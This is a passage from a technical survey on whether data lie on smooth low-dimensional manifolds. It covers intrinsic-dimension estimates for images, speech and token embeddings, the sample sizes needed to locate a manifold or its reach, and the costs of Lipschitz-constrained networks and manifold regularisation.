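Robot arms provide another test in which the true dimension is known. If an arm must keep its hand on a given plane, for instance, mechanics determines how many ways its joints can still move. Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026), in *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, tested seven such constraints on each of two arms. In 13 of the 14 cases the true dimension was between 1 and 6, and the score method matched it every time. The likelihood method underestimated the dimension by more as the dimension grew. In the other case the arm could not move at all, and the score method needed a modification to return zero.

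These successes do not settle the figure of 152 for MNIST, because Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest estimate over many starting points and their method needs an accurate score. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, also use a diffusion model, but they estimate d from how the density changes with the noise level. Noise of standard deviation σ spreads the data's probability over a width of about σ in each of the D − d normal directions, so the log density at a data point is roughly (d − D)·log σ plus a constant. Its slope against log σ is about d − D, which gives d because D is known. On natural images, their estimates changed with the architecture of the diffusion model. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues recommend the estimates for ranking images by complexity, a more modest use than measuring d.

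### How many dimensions do images have?

Pope and colleagues used the likelihood method, with between 3 and 20 neighbours, to estimate the intrinsic dimension of seven image collections. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 9 to 19 for the house numbers of SVHN, 11 to 23 for CIFAR-100, 9 to 26 for the celebrity faces of CelebA, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 22 to 37 for the everyday scenes of MS-COCO. For ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, the estimates were 26 to 43, in an ambient space of 150,528 dimensions.

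To check the method, they generated pictures of basenji dogs with a GAN whose generator takes 128 random numbers as input. They held all but 10 of the inputs at zero, so the pictures could have at most 10 dimensions, and the estimate settled near 10. This rules out a gross failure on realistic images, but only at 10 dimensions, where the likelihood method is nearly right anyway. On the blob images, whose true dimension was 100, the method returned 35 to 40, so ImageNet's true dimension could easily be above 100 even though its estimate was 43. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) treats Pope and colleagues' figures as severe underestimates for this reason.

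Recent comparisons of estimators give more reason to doubt the exact numbers. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got dimension estimates from 3.5 to 26 for 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one) vary. The highest came from a method that fits curved patches to the data and had been one of the best on synthetic shapes. For MNIST images of the digit 1, the estimates ranged from 8 to 85. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux count the high values as errors because the accepted range is 8 to 11. But that range comes from earlier estimates, and the score method gives 66 for the same digit.

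Das, Iosue and Albert (2025), in *HomID*, attribute part of the problem to the shapes used to test estimators. Benchmarks rely heavily on spheres, which bend equally in every direction. The six estimators they tested did worse on nearly all of the paper's own shapes, which bend more in some directions than in others. They say the disagreement on real data means that either the estimators are biased or the manifold hypothesis is false.

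Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use Lipschitz constants to show that a biased estimator can even rank datasets incorrectly by dimension. A map f with constant L sends the ball of radius r around x into the ball of radius Lr around f(x), so the second ball holds at least as much probability as the first. If the data has dimension d near x, the probability near f(x) cannot shrink faster than r^d as r goes to zero. A Lipschitz map can therefore never raise the dimension. Yet when researchers estimate the dimension of images after each layer of a classifier, the estimates typically rise through the early layers before they fall.

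The estimates rise where the true dimension cannot, so their errors must differ from layer to layer. A ranking from neighbour methods therefore needs other evidence to support it. However, the result concerns a network's internal representations and does not show that Pope and colleagues ranked their datasets wrongly.

Pope and colleagues found some support in how much data a classifier needs. They trained networks to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs to the generator. Networks needed more training images to reach a given test error when the generator had more free inputs. Enlarging the images, which raises D but not d, made little difference. This experiment sets the number of free inputs directly, so flaws in the dimension estimators do not affect it. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions also mostly needed more training images,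 though some curves crossed when training images were few, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimates suggested.

There is good evidence that images have low intrinsic dimension, but not for any particular value. Even if the true dimension of ImageNet were ten times the highest estimate, it would be below 0.3% of D. The gap is smaller for MNIST, where the estimate of 152 is almost a fifth of the 784 pixels.

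### One smooth manifold or many pieces?

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) doubt that image datasets have a single dimension throughout, because a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. They propose that the data form several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class.

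Their test for separateness uses a weakness of common image generators. Such a generator is a continuous function of random numbers from a connected region, so the support of its output is also connected and cannot have a clean gap between images of 2s and images of 8s. If the classes are separate, a set of generators, one per class, should beat a single generator given the same total computation.

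Brown and colleagues scored the generated images by FID, a measure of how far they differ statistically from real ones. Using one generator per class instead of a single generator improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST, from 51.2 to 36.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the same images at random made all three scores worse, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On SVHN, a random split did about as well as a split by class. On CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse than a single generator. They attribute this to having too few images per class.

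They call separate pieces the simplest explanation. A weaker explanation also fits: the classes are joined by regions so sparsely populated that a single generator wastes capacity on them. A gap is hard to distinguish from a very sparse connection in a finite sample. The difference may matter little for a classifier, because either leaves room for its output to change between classes.

The evidence that dimension varies is firmer. Brown and colleagues applied the likelihood method to each class separately and found a wide spread in five of six collections, with SVHN the exception. The score method of Stanczuk and colleagues, which has different weaknesses, gives 66 dimensions for the 1s of MNIST and 152 for the 9s. (These are dimensions of the data. The region that a network labels "9" has the full dimension D, because it includes a small ball around any input that the network labels with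 a positive margin.)

Separate pieces of different dimension can each still be smooth, but a shape is not smooth at singularities, such as points where it branches or crosses itself. *HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) introduced a test for singularities. It projects the neighbours of each data point onto their main directions and checks whether they fill a disc evenly, as they would on a manifold. The test found the junctions in road maps and the places where sheets of possible molecular shapes cross. It also picked out anomalous pictures in image data, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true geometry of that data.

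Singularities affect the three readings of "smooth on the data" differently. The extension theorems hold for any set of data points, so a crossing causes no problem under the straight-line reading. The bound relating distance along the manifold to straight-line distance requires a positive reach, and the reach is zero at a crossing.

The best example of a smooth manifold in natural images comes from 3 by 3 pixel patches of photographs, which Carlsson and colleagues studied in 2008. They kept high-contrast patches, subtracted the average brightness and scaled the contrast to a fixed value, which leaves points on a seven-dimensional sphere. The most densely packed points lie near a two-dimensional surface with the shape of a Klein bottle.

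The shape comes from edges and lines. Let u be the position of a pixel measured across a stripe at angle θ. The typical patch then has a brightness pattern of the form

sin φ · u + cos φ · u²,

apart from the adjustments for average and contrast. The term u is an edge, dark on one side and bright on the other, and u² is a line down the middle. The two angles θ and φ are the two dimensions. Turning the stripe by 180° changes u to −u, which reverses the edge but not the line, so it has the same effect as changing φ to −φ. The surface therefore closes up like a tube whose ends meet with one of them reversed, which is a Klein bottle.

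This is a smooth manifold with an explicit formula, but Carlsson and colleagues found it only after setting aside patches from sparser regions of the data. Their result shows that patches are concentrated near a smooth surface, but not that all of them lie on it. It also provides little evidence about whole photographs, which combine thousands of patches and contain objects that hide one another. A union of pieces of different dimensions fits the evidence on whole images better than a single manifold does, but whether the pieces are smooth remains an open question.

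### Speech and other sound

Most arguments that speech lies near a low-dimensional manifold rely on the usual reasoning that a few physical causes produce many measurements. In *Random projection trees for vector quantization* (2008), the causes are the few parameters that describe a speaker's vocal apparatus. In *Graph based manifold regularized deep neural networks for automatic speech recognition* (2016), they are the movements of the tongue, lips and other articulators.

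The argument works better for some representations of sound than for others. The position of the tongue largely determines which frequencies are strong in an "s", but the sound is a turbulent hiss whose waveform never repeats. A few parameters may therefore be enough to describe the frequency content, while the raw waveform varies in many more ways. Music and street noise do not come from a single vocal tract, so the argument does not cover them.

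Estimates of intrinsic dimension agree only loosely. ISOLET is a collection of 6,240 recordings of spoken letters, each reduced to 616 features that mostly describe its frequencies. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got estimates for it ranging from 9 to 54. Even 54 is far below 616, which is reasonable evidence that features of this kind have low intrinsic dimension.

*Speech Recognition Front End Without Information Loss* (2013) looked for manifolds in the waveforms of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It concludes that if they exist, there are too few data available to sample them. In its experiments with spheres, the number of points needed grew roughly like 4^d, where d is the dimension, and its estimates for phonemes ran from about 10 to 60 dimensions. At that rate, a phoneme would need about a million examples at the low end and 10³⁶ at the high end. The paper therefore models the sounds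 in the full space instead of trying to exploit a manifold. Smoothness, the strongest of the claims, thus remains untested for waveforms, and there is less evidence for speech as a whole than Gouk and colleagues suggest by pairing "images and audio" in their argument.

### Text

Text is different because it consists of discrete symbols. A language model splits it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, its *embedding*. The possible texts up to a given length therefore form a finite set of points. Meaningful texts are concentrated in a small part of this set, since almost no random string of tokens makes sense. But a finite set of points has dimension zero, so for text the manifold hypothesis can only mean that the points lie along a smooth, low-dimensional surface when viewed at a coarse enough scale.

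Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on the token embeddings of four open models: GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius r as r increased. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows like r^d, so its logarithm plotted against log r is a straight line with slope d, at least for radii below the reach. A statistically significant change of slope below the reach is therefore evidence against a manifold.

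They found such changes at 68 tokens of GPT2, 33 of Llemma7B, 40 of Mistral7B and 54 of Pythia6.9B. That is only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to look flat around every point. The clearest violation in each model had a p-value below one in a million, after correcting for the number of tests. Many of these tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis that allows the data extra thickness at small scales, so the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. They found no violations in Pythia6.9B, but the hypothesis failed at a few tokens in each of the other models, including "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs.

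The result depends on a guess about the reach, based on inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, the embeddings could still lie on a manifold, but it would bend so sharply that smoothness on the data would mean little. The paper predicts that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but leaves testing this to future experiments.

The estimated dimension of token embeddings depends heavily on scale. Around the median GPT2 token, the estimate is 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones, out of 768 dimensions. For Llemma7B, it falls from 4,096, the dimension of the whole ambient space, to 11. Token embeddings can therefore fairly be described as low-dimensional only at a coarse scale, and there is evidence against smoothness.

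The geometry of individual token embeddings does not fully determine how a model represents a whole text. Schulte and Rügamer estimated dimensions for 10,000 passages inside three language models, using the internal state at the last token. As in image classifiers, the estimates rose through the early layers, but the rise is harder to interpret here because the layers add information from earlier tokens to the last token's state. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem applies directly only to the states of all the tokens taken together.

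For the argument about smoothness, the gaps between tokens matter more than any of these estimates. Token embeddings form a finite set of isolated points, so a bound on the manifold Lipschitz constant places no constraint on the model. A bound on the straight-line constant does, but how tight a constraint it is depends on how far apart training has placed the embeddings. Two words with opposite meanings may end up close together, and a model that has to tell them apart must then change steeply between them.

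## How much data does it take to locate the manifold?

Suppose photographs do lie near a smooth manifold of about 20 dimensions. Nobody has a formula for that manifold, so anyone who wants to make a network smooth on it, or check that the network is smooth there, has to estimate where it lies from a finite set of examples. Statistical theorems show that there is a limit to how fast even the best method's estimate can improve as examples are added, and in 20 dimensions the limit is severe.

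### Hausdorff distance

The usual measure of error is the *Hausdorff distance* between the true manifold M and the estimate M̂. It is the smallest ε such that every point of M is within ε of M̂ and every point of M̂ is within ε of M. Circles of radius 1 and 1.1 with the same centre are 0.1 apart. If M is the smaller circle, an estimate that matches it except for a missing arc of length 0.4 has an error of about 0.2, because the middle of the missing arc is that far from the nearest point of the estimate. Adding one stray point at a distance of 3 from the circle would raise the error to 3.

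The error depends only on the worst point, even if data rarely fall near it. This measure is strict, but a Lipschitz constant also depends on the worst pair of points, so an average error would be of little use for checking one.

### The best possible rate

Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, worked out how fast this error can fall as the number of observations n grows. They assume that M is compact, has no edges and has a reach of at least some fixed τ. Each observation is a random point of M plus noise perpendicular to M, spread evenly over all displacements of length up to σ, where σ is less than τ. The observations therefore fill the tube of radius σ. The *minimax* error is the average error of the best method on whichever manifold is hardest for it. For large n it lies between

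C₁ · (1/n)^(2/(2+d)) and C₂ · (log n / n)^(2/(2+d)),

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n. The ambient dimension D does not appear in the exponent.

The lower bound comes from comparing a flat d-dimensional sheet with a copy that has one low bump of height γ, curved as sharply as the reach allows. The Hausdorff distance between the two is γ. A cap of height γ on a sphere of radius τ has a half-width of about √(2τγ), so the bump covers a share of the sheet proportional to γ^(d/2). The bump shifts the noisy data above it by at most γ, so only a fraction of those points, proportional to γ, fall where data from the flat sheet cannot. One observation therefore distinguishes the sheets with probability proportional to γ^((d+2)/2). If n times this probability is well below 1, most samples contain no such observation, and no method can find the bump. Setting n·γ^((d+2)/2) = 1 gives γ = n^(−2/(d+2)).

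The intrinsic dimension matters because a bump of a given height covers a smaller fraction of the sheet when the sheet has more dimensions. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.005, the bump's half-width is 0.1. On a sheet with sides of length 2, the bump spans a tenth of each side, so it covers at most 1% of a two-dimensional sheet and at most 10^−20 of a 20-dimensional one. Extra normal directions do not reduce this fraction, so D does not appear in the exponent.

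D does affect the constants, and some constants in the proof of the upper bound grow at least exponentially with D. The method that attains the best rate is also impractical. Genovese and colleagues offer a simple alternative that does not require knowing d, but its guaranteed error is of order (log n / n)^(1/D), which shrinks too slowly to be useful for images because their D is so large.

At the best rate, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^((2+d)/2) times as much data. That is 100 times as much for d = 2, 10^11 times for d = 20 and 10^21 times for d = 40, a dimension within the range Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. Doubling the data reduces the error by about 6% when d = 20 and 3% when d = 40.

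These figures describe the hardest manifolds that satisfy the assumptions, and a particular manifold may be easier to locate. For example, if we knew that M was flat and 20-dimensional, 21 noise-free points in general position would determine the plane containing it. Genovese and colleagues also warn that other kinds of noise lead to quite different rates.

### Does extra smoothness help?

A lower bound on the reach limits how sharply the manifold can bend, but its curvature may still change abruptly. *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (Aamari and Levrard, 2017) considers smoother manifolds. Near each point, such a manifold is the graph of a function over the tangent space, with its first k derivatives bounded. With little or no noise, the best possible error is about n^(−k/d), up to a logarithmic factor.

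We can again explain the exponent by considering a bump in the manifold that the sample misses. Sample points on a d-dimensional manifold are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, so a bump of that width can fit between them. If the k-th derivative is bounded, a bump of width w can be at most about w^k high, which here is n^(−k/d).

Cutting the error tenfold now takes 10^(d/k) times as much data. For d = 20, that is 10^10 times as much with k = 2, 100,000 times with k = 4 and 100 times with k = 10. On these numbers, a smooth enough 20-dimensional manifold would be fairly easy to find.

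The exponent doesn't show how much data the improvement requires. Aamari and Levrard's method fits a polynomial of degree k − 1 around each sample point. With k = 10 and d = 20, that polynomial has about 10 million coefficients for each normal direction, and determining them all takes at least as many points in every neighbourhood. The noise must also be no larger than the target error. With a fixed amount of noise and k = 2, their lower bound returns to the exponent 2/(2+d).

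The method also needs d and k as inputs. One can estimate d, and *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) bounds the worst-case error using an estimator based on the length of the shortest tour through the data. It is harder to justify k, because a bump that breaks the smoothness assumption can lie between the sample points, and even k = 2 is an assumption for photographs.

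### Testing whether a manifold exists

A less ambitious goal is to find out whether the data lie near any suitable manifold at all. The test devised by Fefferman and colleagues takes as inputs the four numbers in their strict version of the hypothesis (dimension d, volume V, reach τ and error ε) and an acceptable probability of failure δ. It assumes that the data fit inside a ball of radius 1, and it returns one of two answers:

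- Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance from the data of at most Cε.
- No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance from the data of at most ε/C.

Here C is a constant that depends only on d. Both statements can be true of the same data, in which case either answer counts as correct. The answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order of

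[N · ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N = V · (1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

Like the minimax rate, the sample size has d in its exponents and does not depend on D. The quantity V/τ^d is roughly the number of patches of width τ needed to cover the manifold. Halving the reach multiplies it by 2^d, which is about a million for d = 20. When ε is smaller than τ, the other term in N is larger, and cutting ε tenfold multiplies the sample size by about 10^(2+d/2), or 10^12 for d = 20. This many examples are sufficient, but a better test might need fewer. The running time is a more immediate obstacle, because it grows exponentially in the product of the sample size and V/τ^d.

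We would also learn less about the manifold from a positive answer than from a small Hausdorff distance. With a mean squared distance of 0.01, 1% of the data could lie at a distance of 1 from the manifold. The mean also includes only distances from the data to the manifold, so the manifold can run through regions that contain no data without increasing the mean. A negative answer rules out only manifolds within the chosen limits on volume and reach, so a more tightly folded one might still fit.

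### Why the reach is hard to estimate

All these results assume a lower bound on the reach, and the assumption is necessary. Aamari and Levrard prove that if the reach can be arbitrarily small, no method can reliably estimate the tangent directions at a given point, however large the sample. Two sheets of the manifold could pass so close together near the point that it would be impossible to tell from the data which sheet the point belongs to.

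One could try to estimate the reach, τ, from the same data. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) shows that the reach is always set by either a bottleneck, where facing parts of the manifold are 2τ apart, or a bend as sharp as a circle of radius τ. Their estimator uses the earlier formula for τ but takes the minimum over pairs of sample points instead of all pairs of points on the manifold.

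Even with exact tangent spaces, this estimate is usually too high and never too low, because the sample contains only some of the pairs. Overestimating τ is unsafe because the bound relating distance along the manifold to straight-line distance holds only for points less than 2τ apart, so someone using the estimate will apply the bound to points that are too far apart.

Detecting a bottleneck takes one sample point near each side of it. Detecting the sharpest bend is harder, because it takes two points that are close to the bend and lined up with the direction in which it curves. If nothing limits how quickly the curvature can change, a tiny, sharp bend can always fall between sample points, so no estimator of the reach works uniformly well, even with unlimited data.

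In *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning*, Aamari and colleagues found the best possible rates for estimating the reach of manifolds with k bounded derivatives. With n samples, the error shrinks as n^(−k/d) when a bottleneck sets the reach, the same rate as for locating the manifold, but only as n^(−(k − 2)/d) when curvature sets it. For d = 20 and k = 3, cutting the error tenfold takes about 5 million times as much data for the manifold and 10^20 times as much for a reach set by curvature. So the reach, which the theorems need as an input, can be much harder to estimate than the manifold itself.

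*Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (2020) gives another estimator, but its error bound contains unknown constants, so the bound does not yield a confidence interval. The paper suggests bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data. This measures how much the estimate varies, but it cannot reveal a bend or gap that the original sample missed.

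The earlier circular arc, with its gap of 0.1, is a simple example of the same difficulty, although the theorems above exclude curves with ends. Twenty random points on the arc are about 0.3 apart on average, so a gap of 0.1 would be hard to notice. A complete circle would produce much the same sample, but its reach is 1, while the arc's is 0.05.

### An experiment with known manifolds

The theorems concern worst cases, but Koulakis and Seibold measured how quickly the error falls on actual pictures. They used dSprites and their extended COIL-20, where they control every factor that varies. For dSprites they used 16 values of each factor, which gives 65,536 pictures of each shape when all four factors vary. They also ran versions with d = 1, 2 and 3.

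Their main method is a local linear fit. It takes the training pictures nearest to a test picture (32 of them when d = 4), fits a flat d-dimensional patch to them and projects the test picture onto the patch. They also trained a β-VAE, a neural network that here compresses each picture to ten numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. They used its reconstructions as the estimated manifold.

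The error was the largest distance between any of 500 held-out pictures and its projection or reconstruction. This covers one direction of the Hausdorff distance, from the true manifold to the estimate. They fitted a curve of the form n^(−a) to the errors, and the table compares the fitted exponents a with three theoretical ones.

| Data and method | d | Measured | 1/d | 2/(2+d) | 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
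| dSprites, linear fit | 1 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| dSprites, linear fit | 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| dSprites, linear fit | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| dSprites, linear fit | 4 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 4 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| COIL-20, linear fit | 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Sphere, linear fit | 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Torus, linear fit | 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

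The error fell more slowly than an exponent of 1/d would predict on every image family, though the linear fit for dSprites (d = 4) came close. At an exponent of 0.22, using 100 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8, and cutting it tenfold takes about 35,000 times as much. Extra data reduced the β-VAE's error even less, but its errors did not follow a power law well, so its exponent is a rough estimate.

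Koulakis and Seibold attribute the slow decay to the flat patches, for which they expect an exponent of 1/d. That explanation seems incomplete, because a flat patch of width w departs from a gently curved surface by only about w². If the patches are about as wide as the spacing between points, n^(−1/d), the exponent is 2/d, which is also Aamari and Levrard's rate for k = 2. The same flat patches came close to 2/d on the sphere and the torus, beating 2/(2+d) because the data had no noise. The decay is probably slower here because of the pictures themselves. Once a sharp edge has moved by more than its own width, further movement changes a different set of pixels, so neighbouring training pictures may be too far apart for the manifold between them to look flat.

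The experiment compares only rates. Koulakis and Seibold judged the constants in the bounds too unwieldy to compute, so they moved each theoretical curve up or down until it touched the measured errors. The results therefore do not show whether the theorems predict the actual size of the error.

The reach was hard to estimate even on these pictures. The estimates for a few dSprites classes jumped when the grid was refined, partly because the minimum depends on only a few pairs.

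### Do generative models escape the limits?

Modern image generators produce convincing photographs after training on far fewer than 10^21 examples. This does not contradict the lower bound of Genovese and colleagues, which is a worst-case result that applies to every method of estimating M from a sample, including training a neural network. If we treat the set of a generator's possible outputs as its estimate of M, then for some manifold satisfying the assumptions, that estimate can be no more accurate than the bound allows.

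A generator could still do well on photographs if its architecture happens to suit them, since the bound concerns the hardest manifold and photographs may not be that hard. Some evidence suggests that generators learn real geometry. The diffusion model whose scores nearly recovered the true dimension of the synthetic blob images had learned which directions lead off the manifold, at least near the points tested. The β-VAE result suggests the opposite, but it is weak evidence about current models because it comes from one small network of a 2017 design.

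Good samples can make a generator seem to have located the manifold more fully than it has. A program that stores the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and returns one at random outputs only real photographs, so the distance from its outputs to the support is zero. But measured from the support to the nearest output, the error is as large as the widest gap between training images, and the program contains no information about what lies in those gaps. Real generators do more than memorise, but looking at their outputs one by one tests only whether the outputs are near the support, not whether they cover it.

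Scores such as FID compare whole collections of images, so they can detect large omissions. But they are averages, so if a generator leaves out a region that holds a millionth of the probability, its score will hardly change, even though that region may determine the Hausdorff distance.

Looking at a picture is also an imprecise way to judge whether it lies on the manifold. The changes that made AlexNet label photographs as ostriches were too small to see. A generated picture could be off the manifold by the same distance and still look perfect.

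A network may still learn an accurate classifier from a modest sample, because it can learn a function on the manifold without locating the manifold.

### Checking smoothness on the support

Nobody knows the support of natural images, so we can check a smoothness condition on it only indirectly, using a sample from the support or a model of it.

A sample can show that a function is too steep but not that it is smooth enough, because the sample contains only some of the pairs of points on the support. Take the function that measures distance travelled along the broken circle. With 20 evenly spread points, the first and last are 0.41 apart and their values differ by 5.87, so the largest ratio in the sample is about 14, while the true Lipschitz constant is about 62.

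An estimated manifold fills in the gaps between samples, but its tangent directions can be wrong even when it lies close to the data. Suppose the data fill the horizontal axis from −1 to 1, and let f(x, z) = x + 100z, as in the earlier example. If the estimated manifold is the slightly tilted line z = −0.01x, it is within 0.01 of the data, yet f is zero all along it. A check on this line would give a Lipschitz constant of 0, while the constant on the data is 1. Tangent directions are also harder to estimate than positions. Aamari and Levrard's best rate has the exponent (k − 1)/d for tangent directions and k/d for positions.

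The along-manifold reading requires distances as well as slopes. Aamari and colleagues prove that if an estimate is within ε of M, and ε is at most τ/2, then the shortest path through the tube of radius ε around the estimate has the right length to within a relative error of 2ε/τ. For the broken circle, this bound guarantees an error of at most 20% only if ε is at most 0.005. With ε above 0.05, the tube can close the gap, and the distance between the two ends comes out as 0.1 instead of 6.18.

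If an estimate of M is within ε of M, then the tube of radius ε around the estimate contains M and every path along it. A limit on the slope of f throughout that tube therefore also limits the manifold Lipschitz constant of f. This condition is stricter than smoothness on M alone, since f(x, z) = x + 100z meets a limit of 1 on the data but fails it in the tube. To guarantee smoothness on a support known only approximately, one has to require it throughout a neighbourhood at least as wide as the error in the estimate.

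## How can a network be made smooth on the data alone?

The simplest way to avoid having to locate the support is to make the network smooth everywhere. A limit on the ambient Lipschitz constant covers the data manifold and every tube around it, whatever their shape, and enforcing it requires no examples. The case for enforcing smoothness only on the data therefore depends partly on how much the global limit reduces accuracy.

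### Limiting every layer

A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every layer does, by the product bound. *Spectral normalisation* achieves this for a linear layer by dividing its matrix W by the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. The norm is usually estimated during training by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W, multiplies the result by the transpose of W, and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it approaches ‖W‖₂.

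The iterative estimate approaches the norm from below, so *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) warns that stopping early underestimates the norm and exaggerates the certified radius. Programming errors can have the same effect. The paper describes flaws in the reference code of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that let a model count as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than a 98.42% rate allows.

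Normalisation also flattens a network more than it needs to. If W stretches one direction threefold and leaves another unchanged, dividing by 3 shrinks differences in the second direction to a third. Ten such layers in a row can shrink a difference by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Many newer designs therefore use *orthogonal* matrices, which preserve every distance. One way to get them is to let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and set

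W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where exp is the matrix exponential and θᵀ is the transpose of θ. Every choice of θ gives an orthogonal W. In two dimensions, W is simply a rotation.

The non-linear steps can flatten the network too, since ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, get around this with a layer that computes

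x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

This layer takes one step of gradient descent on a convex function, using the longest step guaranteed not to move any two points further apart. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0. It is a residual layer, meaning that it adds a correction to its input. According to Brau and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU and residual layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. It is unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs.

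### What the global limit costs

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best recent results, with a 1-Lipschitz network called *LipNeXt* that they scaled to two billion parameters. It uses orthogonal matrices and moves information around the image by shifting some of the features by one position. It doesn't use attention for this because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space.

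| Training data | Radius | Accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 plus generated images | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a standard ResNet50, with roughly 25 million parameters, gets about 76% on ImageNet. Making a network smooth therefore now reduces accuracy modestly on CIFAR-10 but still reduces it heavily on ImageNet.

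Both networks in the ImageNet rows have an ambient constant of at most 1, yet their ordinary accuracy differs by 16 percentage points. Hu and colleagues trained each for a radius up to 1.5 times the one they tested, so the second network had to produce much larger margins. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from requiring large margins, which a network that was smooth only in a tube around the data would also have to produce. This fits the earlier argument of Béthune and colleagues that a constant of 1 does not by itself restrict a classifier's decisions.

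The penalty may keep shrinking. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Small datasets are a tighter limit. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that further scaling improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy until they added generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues also know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

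### Penalising the average slope

The oldest way to restrict smoothness to the data is *manifold regularisation*, which Belkin and colleagues introduced for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It adds to the training loss an estimate of

∫ ‖∇_M f(x)‖² dμ(x),

the average squared slope along the manifold M. Here ∇_M f is the part of the gradient that lies in the tangent directions, and μ is the distribution of the data.

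Since nobody knows M, the method replaces it with a graph. Each sample is a node, and the link between samples x_i and x_j has a weight that falls rapidly with distance, usually w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/s) for some scale s. The penalty is

(1/N²) Σ w_ij (f(x_i) − f(x_j))²,

summed over all pairs of the N samples. When two samples are close, the difference in f is roughly the slope in the direction from one to the other, multiplied by the distance. Close neighbours lie in tangent directions, so for evenly spread samples the sum, suitably scaled, approaches the integral as N grows and s shrinks. Labels do not appear in it, which is why unlabelled examples help.

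People call this a Laplacian penalty because it can be computed from the graph *Laplacian*, a matrix with each node's total weight on the diagonal and −w_ij elsewhere. For three points in a row, with links of weight 1 between neighbours and values f = (0, 1, 3), the squared differences add up to 1 + 4 = 5. The Laplacian has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and multiplying it by f on both sides also gives 5.

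The penalty ignores slopes in directions normal to the manifold. It also averages squared slopes over the data, so it can be low even when the manifold Lipschitz constant is very large. For example, a slope of 100 on a ten-thousandth of the data adds 100² × 0.0001 = 1 to the average, as much as a slope of 1 everywhere.

Jin and Rinard point out that the graph approximation needs samples packed densely over the manifold. They conclude that it yields almost no information on the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are so far apart that almost all the graph's weights are negligible. They therefore make neighbours artificially. They create two copies of each image, one by adding a random change of +ε or −ε to every colour value and the other by subtracting the same changes from the original. They then penalise differences between the two copies in the network's outputs and in which ReLUs are active.

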